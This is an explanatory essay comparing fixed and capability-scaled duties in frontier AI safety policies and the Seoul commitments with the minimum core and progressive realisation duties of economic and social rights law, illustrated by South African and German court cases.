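# Fixed minimum duties and capability-scaled duties in frontier AI safety commitments

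## What is the difference between a fixed minimum duty and a duty that grows?

A company that builds advanced AI can promise to test each of its most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. It can also promise to add security as a model becomes more dangerous. The promise to test is a fixed minimum duty, or floor. It binds every party it covers at once, regardless of the party's resources, how capable its model is, or what its rivals do. The promise to add security is a scaled duty, which requires more as some measured quantity increases, in this case the danger of the model.

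Economic and social rights law makes a similar distinction, requiring a state to meet the minimum core of each right immediately and the rest as its resources allow. AI companies combine fixed minimum duties with capability-scaled ones in their frontier safety policies, the published rules a developer uses to test its most capable models and decide what safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy.

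### Models, tests and thresholds

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier models as general-purpose AI models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can stop meeting this definition because better ones have arrived, without becoming any safer. So even a duty to test every frontier model, which is about as fixed as these duties get, applies to a changing set of models.

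A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, with better prompts, extra training or added tools. A capability threshold is a defined level of ability that triggers further safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed.

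There are two main kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can extract from a model. Developers filter the model's answers, watch for misuse and train the model to refuse certain requests. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. A developer of a dangerous model needs both, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that made the model refuse.

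A developer's risk can be measured as absolute risk, which is all the risk its models pose, or as marginal risk, which is only what they add to the risk others already create. If five companies already offer models without safeguards that could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, a sixth company's equally capable model, also without safeguards, poses as much absolute risk as any of the five. But its marginal risk may be close to zero, since anyone it would help could use one of the other models.

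In the first policy of this kind, Anthropic (2023) refused to reason from marginal risk. It measured a model's danger against a world with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Even this "absolute" measure therefore has a baseline. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does allow arguments from marginal risk under certain conditions. This matters for the distinction between floors and scaled duties because, if a developer owes only what its marginal risk calls for, its duty shrinks as its rivals grow more careless and so cannot be a floor.

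### If a model can do X, then safeguard Y

Most scaled duties in frontier safety policies are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these "if-then commitments" as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a fuller version, in which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to get them there. Without the promise to delay, a developer that reached X before finishing Y would be late with its safeguards but would not have to stop. Not every company makes that promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

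In the primer's example, the triggering capability, or tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has that ability, its developer may deploy it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

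Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who think such models will never arrive, because the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond the testing.

It is hard to test whether a model has crossed a tripwire. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, instruct them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Researchers can run approximations, such as using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but these are slow and expensive. Most evaluations at the time of the primer were cheap question-and-answer tests, strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably some way from the tripwire, but doing well is only weak evidence that a model has crossed it. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests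 a buffer, so that safeguards apply once a model seems near the tripwire, before it has plainly crossed it.

Anthropic (2026) described running into this problem in a review of two and a half years of its policy. Its models had come to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in doubtful cases. Some cases do have a firm answer. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. It had never before placed a model at that level.

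A duty that scales with capability, such as an if-then commitment, depends on a fixed minimum duty that is unconditional. Testing is the obvious candidate for that minimum, because a developer that tests only the models it already suspects are dangerous will miss the dangerous ones it does not suspect, and the commitment will never be triggered for them.

### Four questions inside "non-negotiable"

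It is tempting to sort commitments into the negotiable and the non-negotiable and to assume that the floors are the non-negotiable ones. The word tends to merge four separate questions:

1. What triggers the duty? It may apply from the outset, or only after some event, such as a model reaching a capability threshold.
2. Is its content fixed? A duty to publish test results has the same content each time. A duty to keep security "appropriate" to the risk does not.
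3. Does it allow exceptions? One important kind is the competitor clause, a provision that changes a developer's commitments according to what its rivals do.
4. Who can change it? A company may be able to rewrite its own policy, whereas it cannot rewrite a statute.

Answering one of these questions does very little to answer the others. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 has set a capability threshold for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. When a model reaches it, G42 must apply its second level of deployment safeguards and its second level of security. If it cannot achieve that security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

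This duty applies only once a model is capable enough to trigger it. After that, the clause allows no exceptions, even for the cost of the security or a rival that is pulling ahead. The required response is also fixed in advance, and G42 must pause. The commitment looks soft only in who can change it, since G42 wrote the framework and revises it. The only revision G42 promises is to define a more advanced threshold, with stricter safeguards, when a model reaches an existing one.

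G42's pause is strict, but it is not a fixed minimum, because it is a strict limit within a duty that scales with capability. Conversely, a fixed minimum can demand almost nothing, as would a rule that required every developer to publish a safety document but did not specify its contents.

### Scaling by danger and scaling by means

A scaled duty can grow with how dangerous a model's capabilities are (hazard scaling) or with the resources of the party that owes it (resource scaling).

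Frontier safety policies mostly use hazard scaling, which governments encouraged early on. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a non-binding catalogue of practices, said that the demands on a developer should match its models' capabilities because capabilities are "the key driver of risk". Organisations working at lower risk were not expected to consider the same range of measures. By contrast, progressive realisation, the part of a state's duties in rights law that grows, mainly uses resource scaling.

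In AI, hazard scaling and resource scaling often impose similar duties, because the companies with the most dangerous models tend to be rich. The duties differ when a small firm ends up with a dangerous model. Hazard scaling requires the firm to adopt all the safeguards that the model's abilities warrant, while resource scaling requires only those it can afford. A wealthy company with a harmless model would have little to do under hazard scaling, but possibly a great deal under resource scaling.

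The two kinds of duty also differ when a developer runs short of money. In the Carnegie Endowment's weapons example, a developer that cannot implement the safeguards goes without the model, and its lack of money does not reduce the duty. Under pure resource scaling, a developer with less money has a smaller duty. This is hard to defend when the danger falls mainly on outsiders, because a company's tight budget does not lessen the harm to them.

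Scaling duties to a developer's resources is easier to justify when the burden is administrative. In a footnote to its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic proposes that whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses should try to spare smaller ones "unnecessary compliance burden". Even then, whether the burden is unnecessary depends partly on the model's danger, since a small developer with a dangerous model could hardly call the analysis unnecessary.

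### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

The if-then approach emerged in 2023, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, since renamed METR, were developing the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited both. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and it committed to pause whenever it became able to build more powerful models before it could follow the matching safety procedures. The company acknowledged that the analogy was weak in one respect, because its upper levels covered systems nobody had yet built, while the top biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens.

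OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework, which said it would deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, described critical capability levels but, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, let the company choose the safeguards for each level case by case.

Companies jointly adopted the approach that same month. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, G42, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

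The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Under the commitments, signatories assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them. They describe the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches or passes one. They assign responsibility and sufficient resources inside the company. They also report publicly on how they are implementing the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

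"In the extreme", signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

Several of these commitments are written as fixed minimums. Every signatory must publish a framework and must assess a model's risks before deploying it, regardless of the company's size or how safe the model looks compared with its rivals'. The commitment not to develop or deploy a model resembles G42's pause because risk triggers it, its content is fixed, and the paragraph containing it makes no exception for cost or competition. The promise to "continually invest" in better risk assessment and mitigation is harder to classify. It clearly implies a duty that grows, but it doesn't specify how to measure that growth, so an outsider could not readily tell whether a company had kept it.

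Here too, the weakness is that companies can change the terms. Each company sets its own thresholds, though it should take input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". It may define them by model capability, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to stop. The UK and Republic of Korea governments also recorded that signatories' approaches "may evolve" with the science, in which case the companies owe the public an update with their reasons. Under this wording, a signatory can loosen its approach and still meet its commitment if it publishes an explanation.

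## How does economic and social rights law separate minimum duties from progressive ones?

States that join the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) choose most of their own measures, much as companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds. But an outside group of experts, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, examines states' reports and judges whether their measures were enough. The Committee also explains how it reads the treaty in "general comments", which are influential but which states never signed. The treaty does not mention the minimum core obligation, the duty to secure at least the essential level of each right. The Committee set out that duty in one of these comments, *General Comment No. 3* (1990).

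### Article 2(1), phrase by phrase

Article 2(1) of the Covenant sets out the general duty. Each state that joins the Covenant undertakes "to take steps" towards fully securing rights that include health, food, housing, education and social security. It must use the "maximum of its available resources" but may reach the goal "progressively".

The duty "to take steps" is unqualified. The Committee noted that states undertake "to act" in the French text and "to adopt measures" in the Spanish. A state must start within a reasonably short time after the Covenant enters into force for it, and its steps must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". Article 2(1) also calls for "all appropriate means", particularly legislation, though passing laws is not enough to satisfy the duty. A state can choose the means that suit its circumstances and should explain its choice to the Committee, which makes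 the final decision on whether the state did everything appropriate.

The phrase "to the maximum of its available resources" scales a state's duty to its means. Even poor states must use the most they have, and the Committee counts help offered by other countries and international bodies as "available". The Committee also regards international cooperation as an obligation of every state, especially those able to assist others, but it did not specify how much any state must contribute.

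The phrase "achieving progressively" reflects the fact that no state can fully secure all these rights quickly. The Covenant's sister treaty, on civil and political rights, instead requires states to respect and ensure its rights immediately. The Committee called progressive realisation a "necessary flexibility device", but also interpreted the phrase as imposing a duty to move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible" towards the full right. A poor country may therefore lawfully move slowly, but it may not put off starting.

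### What every state owes at once

Besides the duty to take steps, the Committee identified non-discrimination as an immediate duty. Article 2(2) requires states to guarantee the Covenant's rights without discrimination by race, sex, religion, political opinion, birth and other grounds. In *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps* (2007), a statement on how it would judge states' use of resources, the Committee reasoned that this duty need not wait because ending discrimination, such as unequal pay for women doing equal work, often takes legislation and not necessarily much money. It reasoned similarly about the duty to respect rights, which means not interfering with what people already enjoy. This costs less than protecting people from third parties or providing them with services.

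However, cost does not fully explain which duties the law makes immediate. In *Economic, social and cultural rights* (2017), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights pointed out that a fair trial requires trained judges and legal aid, yet nobody treats fair trials as a distant aspiration. The ban on discrimination also depends partly on resources, since Article 2(3) lets developing countries decide how far to guarantee economic rights to non-nationals.

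Several other duties apply even when a state demonstrably lacks the money. It must still monitor how many people go without their rights and have a strategy for changing that. It must also protect its most vulnerable people through "relatively low-cost targeted programmes" and strive for the widest enjoyment of rights that conditions allow. The duties to monitor and to plan are minimum duties in the full sense, but modest ones, since a government could meet both while many of its people were hungry.

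### The minimum core and the presumption of breach

The minimum core is the Committee's attempt to define a more substantive minimum duty. In paragraph 10 of General Comment No. 3, drawing on more than a decade of state reports, the Committee concluded that every state must secure "minimum essential levels" of each right. A state is "prima facie" failing in its obligations if any significant number of people in the country lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, meaning the Committee presumes a breach until the state shows otherwise. The Committee did not specify how many people count as a significant number. It argued that without such a minimum, the Covenant would lose most of its reason for existing.

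The state can rebut the presumption. Under the same paragraph, any assessment of the core must take account of the country's resource constraints. But a state that blames a shortfall on lack of resources must show that it made every effort to use all the resources it had to meet its minimum obligations, "as a matter of priority". A government that had spent all its money could still fail this test if it had built a specialist hospital in the capital while villages had no nurses.

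On this version, a lack of resources can excuse a state's failure to meet the minimum core, so the core, like the rest of each right, depends on resources and is not strictly a floor. The core still requires the state to put essentials first in its budget, and it places the burden of proof on the state. The High Commissioner also concludes that essentials take priority, and notes that UN treaty bodies have recommended that states ring-fence social budgets even in economic crises and natural disasters.

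### Can scarcity excuse a shortfall in the core?

Ten years later the Committee wrote a much stricter rule. In *General Comment No. 14* (2000), on the right to health, it listed core duties that include at least the following:

- access to health services without discrimination
- enough safe and nutritious food to keep everyone free from hunger
- basic shelter, sanitation and safe water
- essential drugs, as the World Health Organization defines them
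- fair distribution of health facilities, goods and services
- a national public health strategy based on epidemiological evidence

The Committee wrote that a state cannot justify failing to meet these duties "under any circumstances whatsoever". It called them "non-derogable", meaning that a state may not suspend them even in an emergency.

Suppose a government spends all it can, accepts all the aid on offer, and puts water ahead of everything but food, yet still cannot get safe water to a tenth of its people. It has a good case for rebutting the presumption of breach under General Comment No. 3, but under General Comment No. 14 it is in breach even though it could not have prevented this.

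The strict rule has some merit, because if scarcity excuses a shortfall, people in the poorest countries will have the least protection, though they need a minimum most. A finding of breach might also put pressure on richer states, since the Committee says that helping developing countries meet their core duties is "particularly incumbent" on those able to do so.

But the strict rule fits the treaty badly. Article 2(1) limits what each state undertakes to the maximum of its available resources, and a general comment cannot amend it. The rule also fits poorly with the start of its own paragraph, which distinguishes a state that is unable to comply from one that is unwilling. That distinction serves no purpose if inability is never an excuse. Some of the listed duties, such as having a strategy, cost little, but supplying food, housing and water to a whole population is expensive.

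The Committee returned to the softer wording in 2007, when General Comment No. 19, on social security, repeated the 1990 test for a state that blames a lack of resources for failing to meet its core duties. The comment also advises a state that cannot afford minimum benefits for every risk to consult widely and choose a core group of risks to cover. The 2007 statement on resources restates the 1990 test for the core duties under every Covenant right, and the High Commissioner's 2017 report also uses it. GI-ESCR, an advocacy organisation for these rights, still takes the strict reading and describes minimum core obligations as "not contingent on resources".

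Most of these later texts therefore support the version that a state can rebut, but the Committee has not withdrawn General Comment No. 14. One rule would partly reconcile the two positions. States would be bound absolutely by the core duties that mainly require fair rules and planning, but could cite a lack of resources for those that require large supplies of food, water or medicine. That rule would be sensible, but General Comment No. 14 does not contain it, and how strictly the minimum duties bind states remains in dispute.

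### When a state goes backwards

A state far above the minimum core can still do wrong by cutting what it already provides. Non-retrogression is the presumption against deliberately lowering a level of protection already reached. *Unwinding Retrogression*, an article on the doctrine's history, notes that the phrase "deliberately retrogressive measures" was introduced in just one sentence of an early general comment. That sentence, in paragraph 9 of General Comment No. 3, calls for "the most careful consideration" of such measures and full justification in light of all the Covenant's rights and the full use of available resources.

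By 2000 the wording on retrogressive measures had become stricter. General Comment No. 14 sets a "strong presumption" against them and puts the burden of proof on the state, which must show that it first considered all the alternatives. Under General Comment No. 19, the Committee looks at whether the state had a reasonable justification, examined alternatives comprehensively and gave the people affected a genuine part in the decision. It also considers whether the measure discriminates, does lasting or unreasonable damage, or leaves anyone without the essential minimum, and whether there was an independent review.

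After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments cut social spending, some as a condition of loans. In *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (2016), the Committee accepted that retrogressive measures may sometimes be unavoidable. Such measures must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm economic and social rights more. They must also last only as long as needed, not discriminate, and leave the minimum core intact. A government that accepts a loan condition requiring unjustifiable retrogressive measures violates the Covenant.

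The High Commissioner defines a retrogressive measure as one that directly or indirectly reduces people's enjoyment of their rights, and reports that some UN experts have objected even to spending freezes. A freeze leaves the budget unchanged, but that budget buys less for each person when prices or the population rise.

Non-retrogression protects the level a state has already reached, so that level rises as the state improves, whereas the minimum core is meant to be the same everywhere. A rich state that cuts an excellent health service back to a good one has to justify the cut even if everyone's care stays well above the minimum, while a poor state that never had such a service has no cut to justify.

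Both doctrines apply when a state cuts so deeply that people fall below the core. The 2016 statement rules out such cuts, and General Comment No. 14 calls them a violation. So a state might be able to plead scarcity for never having reached the minimum, but not for choosing to drop below it. This is not quite settled, because the Committee's 2007 statement lists damage to the minimum core as one of several factors to weigh when a state blames a retrogressive step on its resources, which implies that other factors could outweigh it.

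### How the Committee judges "maximum available resources"

International human rights law has no formula for converting a country's wealth into a level of duty, and the High Commissioner acknowledges that it does not fix a percentage of the budget for health or schools. Governments have sometimes set their own figures. In 2001, African states pledged to spend at least 15% of their annual budgets on improving health. Ten years later, one country had reached the target and eleven had reduced their health spending.

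The Committee looks for signs that a state could have done more. It has compared spending between countries at similar stages of development. It has criticised states that left social budgets unspent or spent far more on the military than on health and education. Corruption counts against a state because it diverts money that was available. The High Commissioner would also consider how much a government could raise, for example through better tax collection. Otherwise, a state could reduce its duties by choosing to collect less tax.

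During negotiations over a procedure for individual complaints, according to a UN Human Rights Council record, Canada and the United States argued that it would be hard to judge progressive duties without interfering in governments' decisions about resources. Nigeria saw a particular difficulty for developing countries. South Africa maintained that courts and similar bodies could rule on all economic and social rights.

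The Committee's 2007 statement was partly a response to these worries. The Committee said it would consider whether a state's steps were deliberate, concrete and targeted, how long they took, and whether the state had used its discretion without discrimination or arbitrariness. Where a state had several policies to choose from, the Committee would consider whether it chose the one that least restricted Covenant rights. The Committee would also consider whether the state took account of disadvantaged people and put grave situations first.

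When a state cites "resource constraints" to justify a retrogressive step, the Committee considers the country's level of development, whether it is in recession, and whether it also has serious expenses from a disaster or war. It also considers whether the state looked for low-cost options, sought foreign help, or turned down offers of help without sufficient reason. States have a "margin of appreciation", or room to choose the policies that suit them, and the Committee gives great weight to whether they chose openly and with public participation.

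The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2008) created the complaints procedure, and its Article 8(4) takes a similar approach. The Committee must consider "the reasonableness of the steps taken" and bear in mind that a state may choose among a range of policies. So a state does not lose a case merely because the Committee would have preferred, for example, a different vaccination campaign. The Protocol binds only states that join it. It came into force in May 2013, and 22 states had ratified it by May 2017.

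Article 8(4) does not mention the minimum core, so it leaves open whether a shortfall in the core triggers the 1990 presumption of breach or is one factor in deciding whether the state acted reasonably. When evidence is limited, a state that cannot account for its budget would lose under the presumption but might get the benefit of the doubt under a general test of reasonableness.

### The same vaccination gap in a poor state and a rich one

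Two imaginary states, one poor and one rich, have joined the Protocol. In each, three in ten children have not had routine vaccines because clinics lack doses and staff. Families in both states complain to the Committee after exhausting domestic legal remedies.

Vaccination plausibly belongs to "essential primary health care". The Committee treats the 1978 Alma-Ata Declaration as guidance on core health duties, and the Declaration includes immunisation in primary care. Under the 1990 test, both states therefore start out presumptively in breach regardless of their wealth, although wealth matters a great deal afterwards.

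| What is at issue | Who has to show it | Poor state | Rich state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many children lack vaccines | The families | Coverage data, which the state must collect however poor it is | The same data |
| Resources were too short | The state | Budgets showing that doses, cold storage and staff cost more than it could raise at home or obtain in aid | Almost impossible to show |
| The state used all it had and put essentials first | The state | Health money fully spent, basic care funded before specialist care, cheap campaigns for the children at most risk | The same proof, which similar countries with full coverage would undermine |
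| A deliberate cut was justified, if coverage fell because of one | The state | Recession or disaster, alternatives examined, families consulted, an end date | The same proof, with more alternatives to rule out |

The poor state could win, and its best evidence would be a record of asking for aid and a vaccination plan that reached remote districts first. It would probably lose if it had refused a donor's offer of the missing doses without good reason, or had left part of its health budget unspent. The rich state would probably lose simply because it had the resources.

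The rich state would have a better answer if its clinics had enough vaccine and parents were refusing it. The 1990 presumption applies when people are deprived of essential care, and a family that declines a free vaccine is not obviously deprived of it. The right to health also includes freedom from medical treatment without consent, with narrow exceptions that include controlling communicable disease. The dispute would then be about whether the state had made reasonable efforts to inform and persuade parents, rather than about money. The 2007 statement puts the burden of proof on the state if it took no steps or took retrogressive ones. It does not clearly do so if the steps were merely weak, although in General Comment No. 19 the Committee expects states to show that they took the necessary steps.

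General Comment No. 14 changes less here than its language suggests, because it puts immunisation on a second list of duties "of comparable priority", and its rule against excuses mentions only the core list. Lawyers for the families could argue that vaccines belong on the core list as essential drugs, since the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines includes them, but the separate entry for immunisation counts against that argument. So even under this strict comment, the poor state can probably cite a lack of resources to excuse its low coverage. Neither state would have an excuse if its clinics were turning away children from an ethnic minority or if it had no public health strategy, because both failures breach duties on the core list.

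If the Committee finds a violation, it can recommend compensation for the victims, suggest goals and low-cost measures, and ask the state to report on what it has done. If the poor state consents, the Committee can also tell UN agencies that the country needs technical help. Neither state has to follow the recommendations, but the Protocol requires each to give the Committee's views "due consideration" and reply in writing within six months.

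## Has the minimum core worked in courts and in monitoring?

National courts are a harder test of the minimum core than the UN Committee, because their orders bind governments while the Committee can only make recommendations. South Africa's constitution seemed well suited to the idea, since it gives everyone rights of access to housing, health care, food, water and social security, and borrows the phrase "progressive realisation" from international law. Litigants asked the Constitutional Court three times between 2000 and 2009 to read a guaranteed minimum, or a fixed quantity, into these rights. The Court refused each time, although the claimants in the first two cases still won some relief.

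### Grootboom: a duty to have a plan for the desperate

Irene Grootboom lived in Wallacedene, a squatter settlement near Cape Town with no water supply or sewage removal. Some residents had spent seven years on the waiting list for subsidised housing. In late September 1998 she and others began moving onto private land the authorities had earmarked for low-cost homes. The owner obtained an eviction order, and in May 1999 the municipality paid for the eviction, which took place a day early. The evictors bulldozed and burnt the families' homes. The families then camped on a sports field under plastic sheeting as the winter rains began.

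A lower court ordered the state to shelter the children and their parents, suggesting that tents, portable latrines and a regular water supply would be the bare minimum. When the government appealed, the Human Rights Commission and a university law centre argued that adults without children were also entitled to shelter. They relied on the Committee's 1990 comment, under which basic shelter is part of the minimum core.

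In *Government of the Republic of South Africa versus Irene Grootboom and Others*, Justice Yacoob (2000) wrote for a unanimous court that it did not know enough to define a minimum core. The Committee had spent years reading reports from many states, and the Court had no comparable information. Some people needed land, others needed land and a house, and others needed only finance. It was also unclear whether to define the core for everyone or for particular groups. Yacoob thought that a court with enough evidence might still use a minimum core to help decide whether a government had acted reasonably.

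He applied a test of reasonableness. Under this test, a court asks whether the government has a coherent, staffed and funded programme that can make progress and that officials carry out reasonably. The court does not ask whether the government could have chosen a better policy or spent its money more wisely. The programme must also respond to the people in most urgent need, even if it is already improving the national statistics.

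The national housing programme failed on that last point because it offered nothing to people with no roof. Builders in the Western Cape completed about 22,000 houses a year while demand grew by 20,000, so the backlog could fall by only about 2,000 a year. At that pace, clearing the Cape Town metropolitan area's shortage of 206,000 homes would take more than a century. The Court declared that the state had to include relief for people with no roof, but it set aside the order for shelter and held that nobody could claim housing on demand.

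This is a fixed minimum duty of a kind. Every housing programme must do something for desperate people, whatever else it does, but no particular person can insist on being helped now. The families already knew how much this limit matters, because the government had offered them a site with basic services at the appeal hearing and then failed to keep its promise. They were back in court about four months after the offer.

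### Treatment Action Campaign: a cheap drug and an unreasonable restriction

Nevirapine, taken once each by mother and baby around the time of birth, reduces the risk that a mother with HIV will pass it to her child. The South African government estimated that about 70,000 children a year were catching HIV from their mothers. The national regulator had approved the drug, and its manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years. But the government confined it to two research sites in each province, where it planned to study the treatment for two years. Doctors at other public hospitals could not prescribe it, although private doctors could.

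The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group, sued to make nevirapine available wherever a doctor thought it appropriate. The argument for a minimum core came from two friends of the court, the Community Law Centre (CLC) and the Institute for Democracy in South Africa (IDASA). They argued that the right to health care has a core that each person can demand, and that this core includes nevirapine.

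South Africa's Constitutional Court rejected that argument in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). The constitution sets out the right to health care in one subsection and the state's duty, limited by its resources, in the next. The court read the two together and found no separate right to a minimum core exempt from the resource limit. It thought that giving everyone even a core service immediately was impossible, and that courts were badly placed to make the factual and political enquiries needed to set a minimum.

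The campaigners won anyway. The government's main cost concerns were formula milk, counselling and follow-up care, but the judges held that these costs were irrelevant to providing a single dose at a hospital that could already test and counsel its patients. They ordered the government to lift the restriction without delay and to take reasonable measures to extend testing and counselling elsewhere. That extension would take time, which mattered more in the rural Northern Province, where fewer than 15% of fixed clinics offered HIV testing, than in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, where all of them did. A guaranteed core would have given women in both provinces the same claim.

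### Mazibuko: 25, 42 or 50 litres

The third case was about how much free water Johannesburg had to provide. The city could not account for about three-quarters of the water it pumped into Soweto. Much of it leaked from corroded pipes or was not paid for. In 2004 the city began replacing the pipes in Phiri, one of Soweto's oldest districts, and offering residents either a restricted yard tap or a prepaid meter. The meter supplied 6,000 litres a month free, then shut off until the household bought more. Five residents challenged the policy and asked for 50 free litres per person per day.

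The city had taken its allowance from a national regulation, which set the minimum at 25 litres per person per day or 6,000 litres per household per month, amounts that match for a household of eight. The High Court preferred the residents' figure. In *City of Johannesburg v L Mazibuko* (2009), the Supreme Court of Appeal replaced it with 42 litres per person per day, which the city had to provide to people who could not pay, as far as its resources reasonably allowed.

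| Decision-maker | Free water per person per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City of Johannesburg | 25 litres, or 6,000 litres per household per month | The policy under challenge |
| High Court, April 2008 | 50 litres | City must supply it to the claimants and similar residents |
| Supreme Court of Appeal, March 2009 | 42 litres | City must rewrite its policy and meanwhile supply 42 litres to registered poor account holders in Phiri |
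| Constitutional Court, October 2009 | No figure | City's policy stands |

In *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg*, Justice O'Regan (2009) gave two main reasons for not setting a minimum amount of water. First, the constitution requires reasonable progress within available resources, so nobody can immediately claim a specific amount. Second, elected governments are better placed than judges to choose targets, because they can investigate conditions and voters can punish them for choosing badly. The experts in the case disagreed widely about how much water is sufficient, partly because the answer depends on how the water is delivered and what people use it for.

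In Mazibuko, the residents argued that 50 litres of water was the full amount a dignified life requires, not a minimum, so the case is an imperfect test of the minimum core. O'Regan treated their claim as a more ambitious version of the minimum core argument and rejected it for the same reasons.

O'Regan then found the policy reasonable. An average Johannesburg household had 3.2 people, so the free allowance came to about 60 litres per person per day. Plots in Phiri were more crowded, with an average of 8.8 people sharing one connection, which left about 23 litres each. The 20 people on Lindiwe Mazibuko's plot had 10 litres each. O'Regan acknowledged the unevenness but accepted the city's evidence that it could not keep track of how many people lived on each plot. Raising the allowance for every plot would have been expensive and would have given the most extra water per person to the least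 crowded plots.

The city also helped its case by continuing to revise the policy. From 2007 it gave registered poor households another 4,000 free litres a month, although by that January only 118,000 of the at least 500,000 households that seemed to qualify had registered. O'Regan wrote that the Court might well have found the policy unreasonable if the city had never revisited its allowance.

Activists were dismayed by the judgment, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*, a case summary from a network of rights organisations. O'Regan had anticipated the complaint that such lawsuits were now futile. She argued that litigation had forced the city to explain its policy in detail and may have prompted it to improve the policy while the case was running. That is a real benefit, but a reasonableness test mostly secures explanations, and twenty people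 sharing 200 litres a day also needed more water.

### Germany: a minimum that parliament calculates and judges check

Germany's constitution does not mention a minimum income, but its Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to one from the duty to protect human dignity and the principle of the social welfare state. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* dealt with benefits under the Hartz IV welfare reform. In 2005, a single adult in western Germany received €345 a month, plus housing and heating. A partner received 90% of the €345, and a child under 14 received 60%, or €207.

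The right covers physical needs such as food, clothing and health, as well as a minimum of social, cultural and political life. Parliament may not abolish the right, and each person in need must have a legal claim to the benefit. But the judges accepted that the constitution does not specify an amount. What people need depends on prices, technology and what a society regards as a decent life, and parliament must assess these and keep its assessment up to date.

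The Court therefore reviewed the benefit in two stages. It first found that the amounts were not "evidently insufficient". It then checked how parliament had arrived at them. Lawmakers had to choose a suitable method, gather the relevant facts, keep each step of the calculation within justifiable limits and disclose their working. If they did not disclose it properly, the benefit would be unconstitutional for that reason alone.

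The Court accepted parliament's basic method. Parliament had used a national survey to find out what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, leaving out people who lived mainly on social assistance, and counted a share of that spending towards the benefit. But it had departed from this method in several places without good reason. It had not worked out children's needs at all and had set their benefit at 60% of the adult rate. The Court held the benefit rules unconstitutional for both adults and children, but left them in force until parliament replaced them.

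This approach made the minimum workable because the judges didn't have to decide how much food or transport a dignified life requires. They only had to check whether parliament had followed its own method. The case note *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World* reads the judgment as a demand for consistency. The weakness is that parliament could, in principle, have met that demand by justifying the same €345 with better arithmetic.

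The first stage of review provides some protection against that. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012*, cash benefits for asylum seekers failed at this stage because parliament had not changed them since 1993. ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010* records that the revised Hartz IV benefits survived a challenge in 2014. The guarantee had a wide reach, since about 6.7 million people received benefits under the scheme.

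### What belongs in the core?

Courts have had difficulty deciding what the core contains, and the academic dispute is mainly about the same question. Young (2008), in *The Minimum Core of Economic and Social Rights*, examines several rival ways of defining the core. One starts from basic needs, but what people need depends on the purpose, since bare survival takes less food, space and schooling than holding a job or taking part in politics. Another starts from values such as dignity, equality and freedom. These can support a more generous core, as when the German judges included social life, but people interpret them differently.

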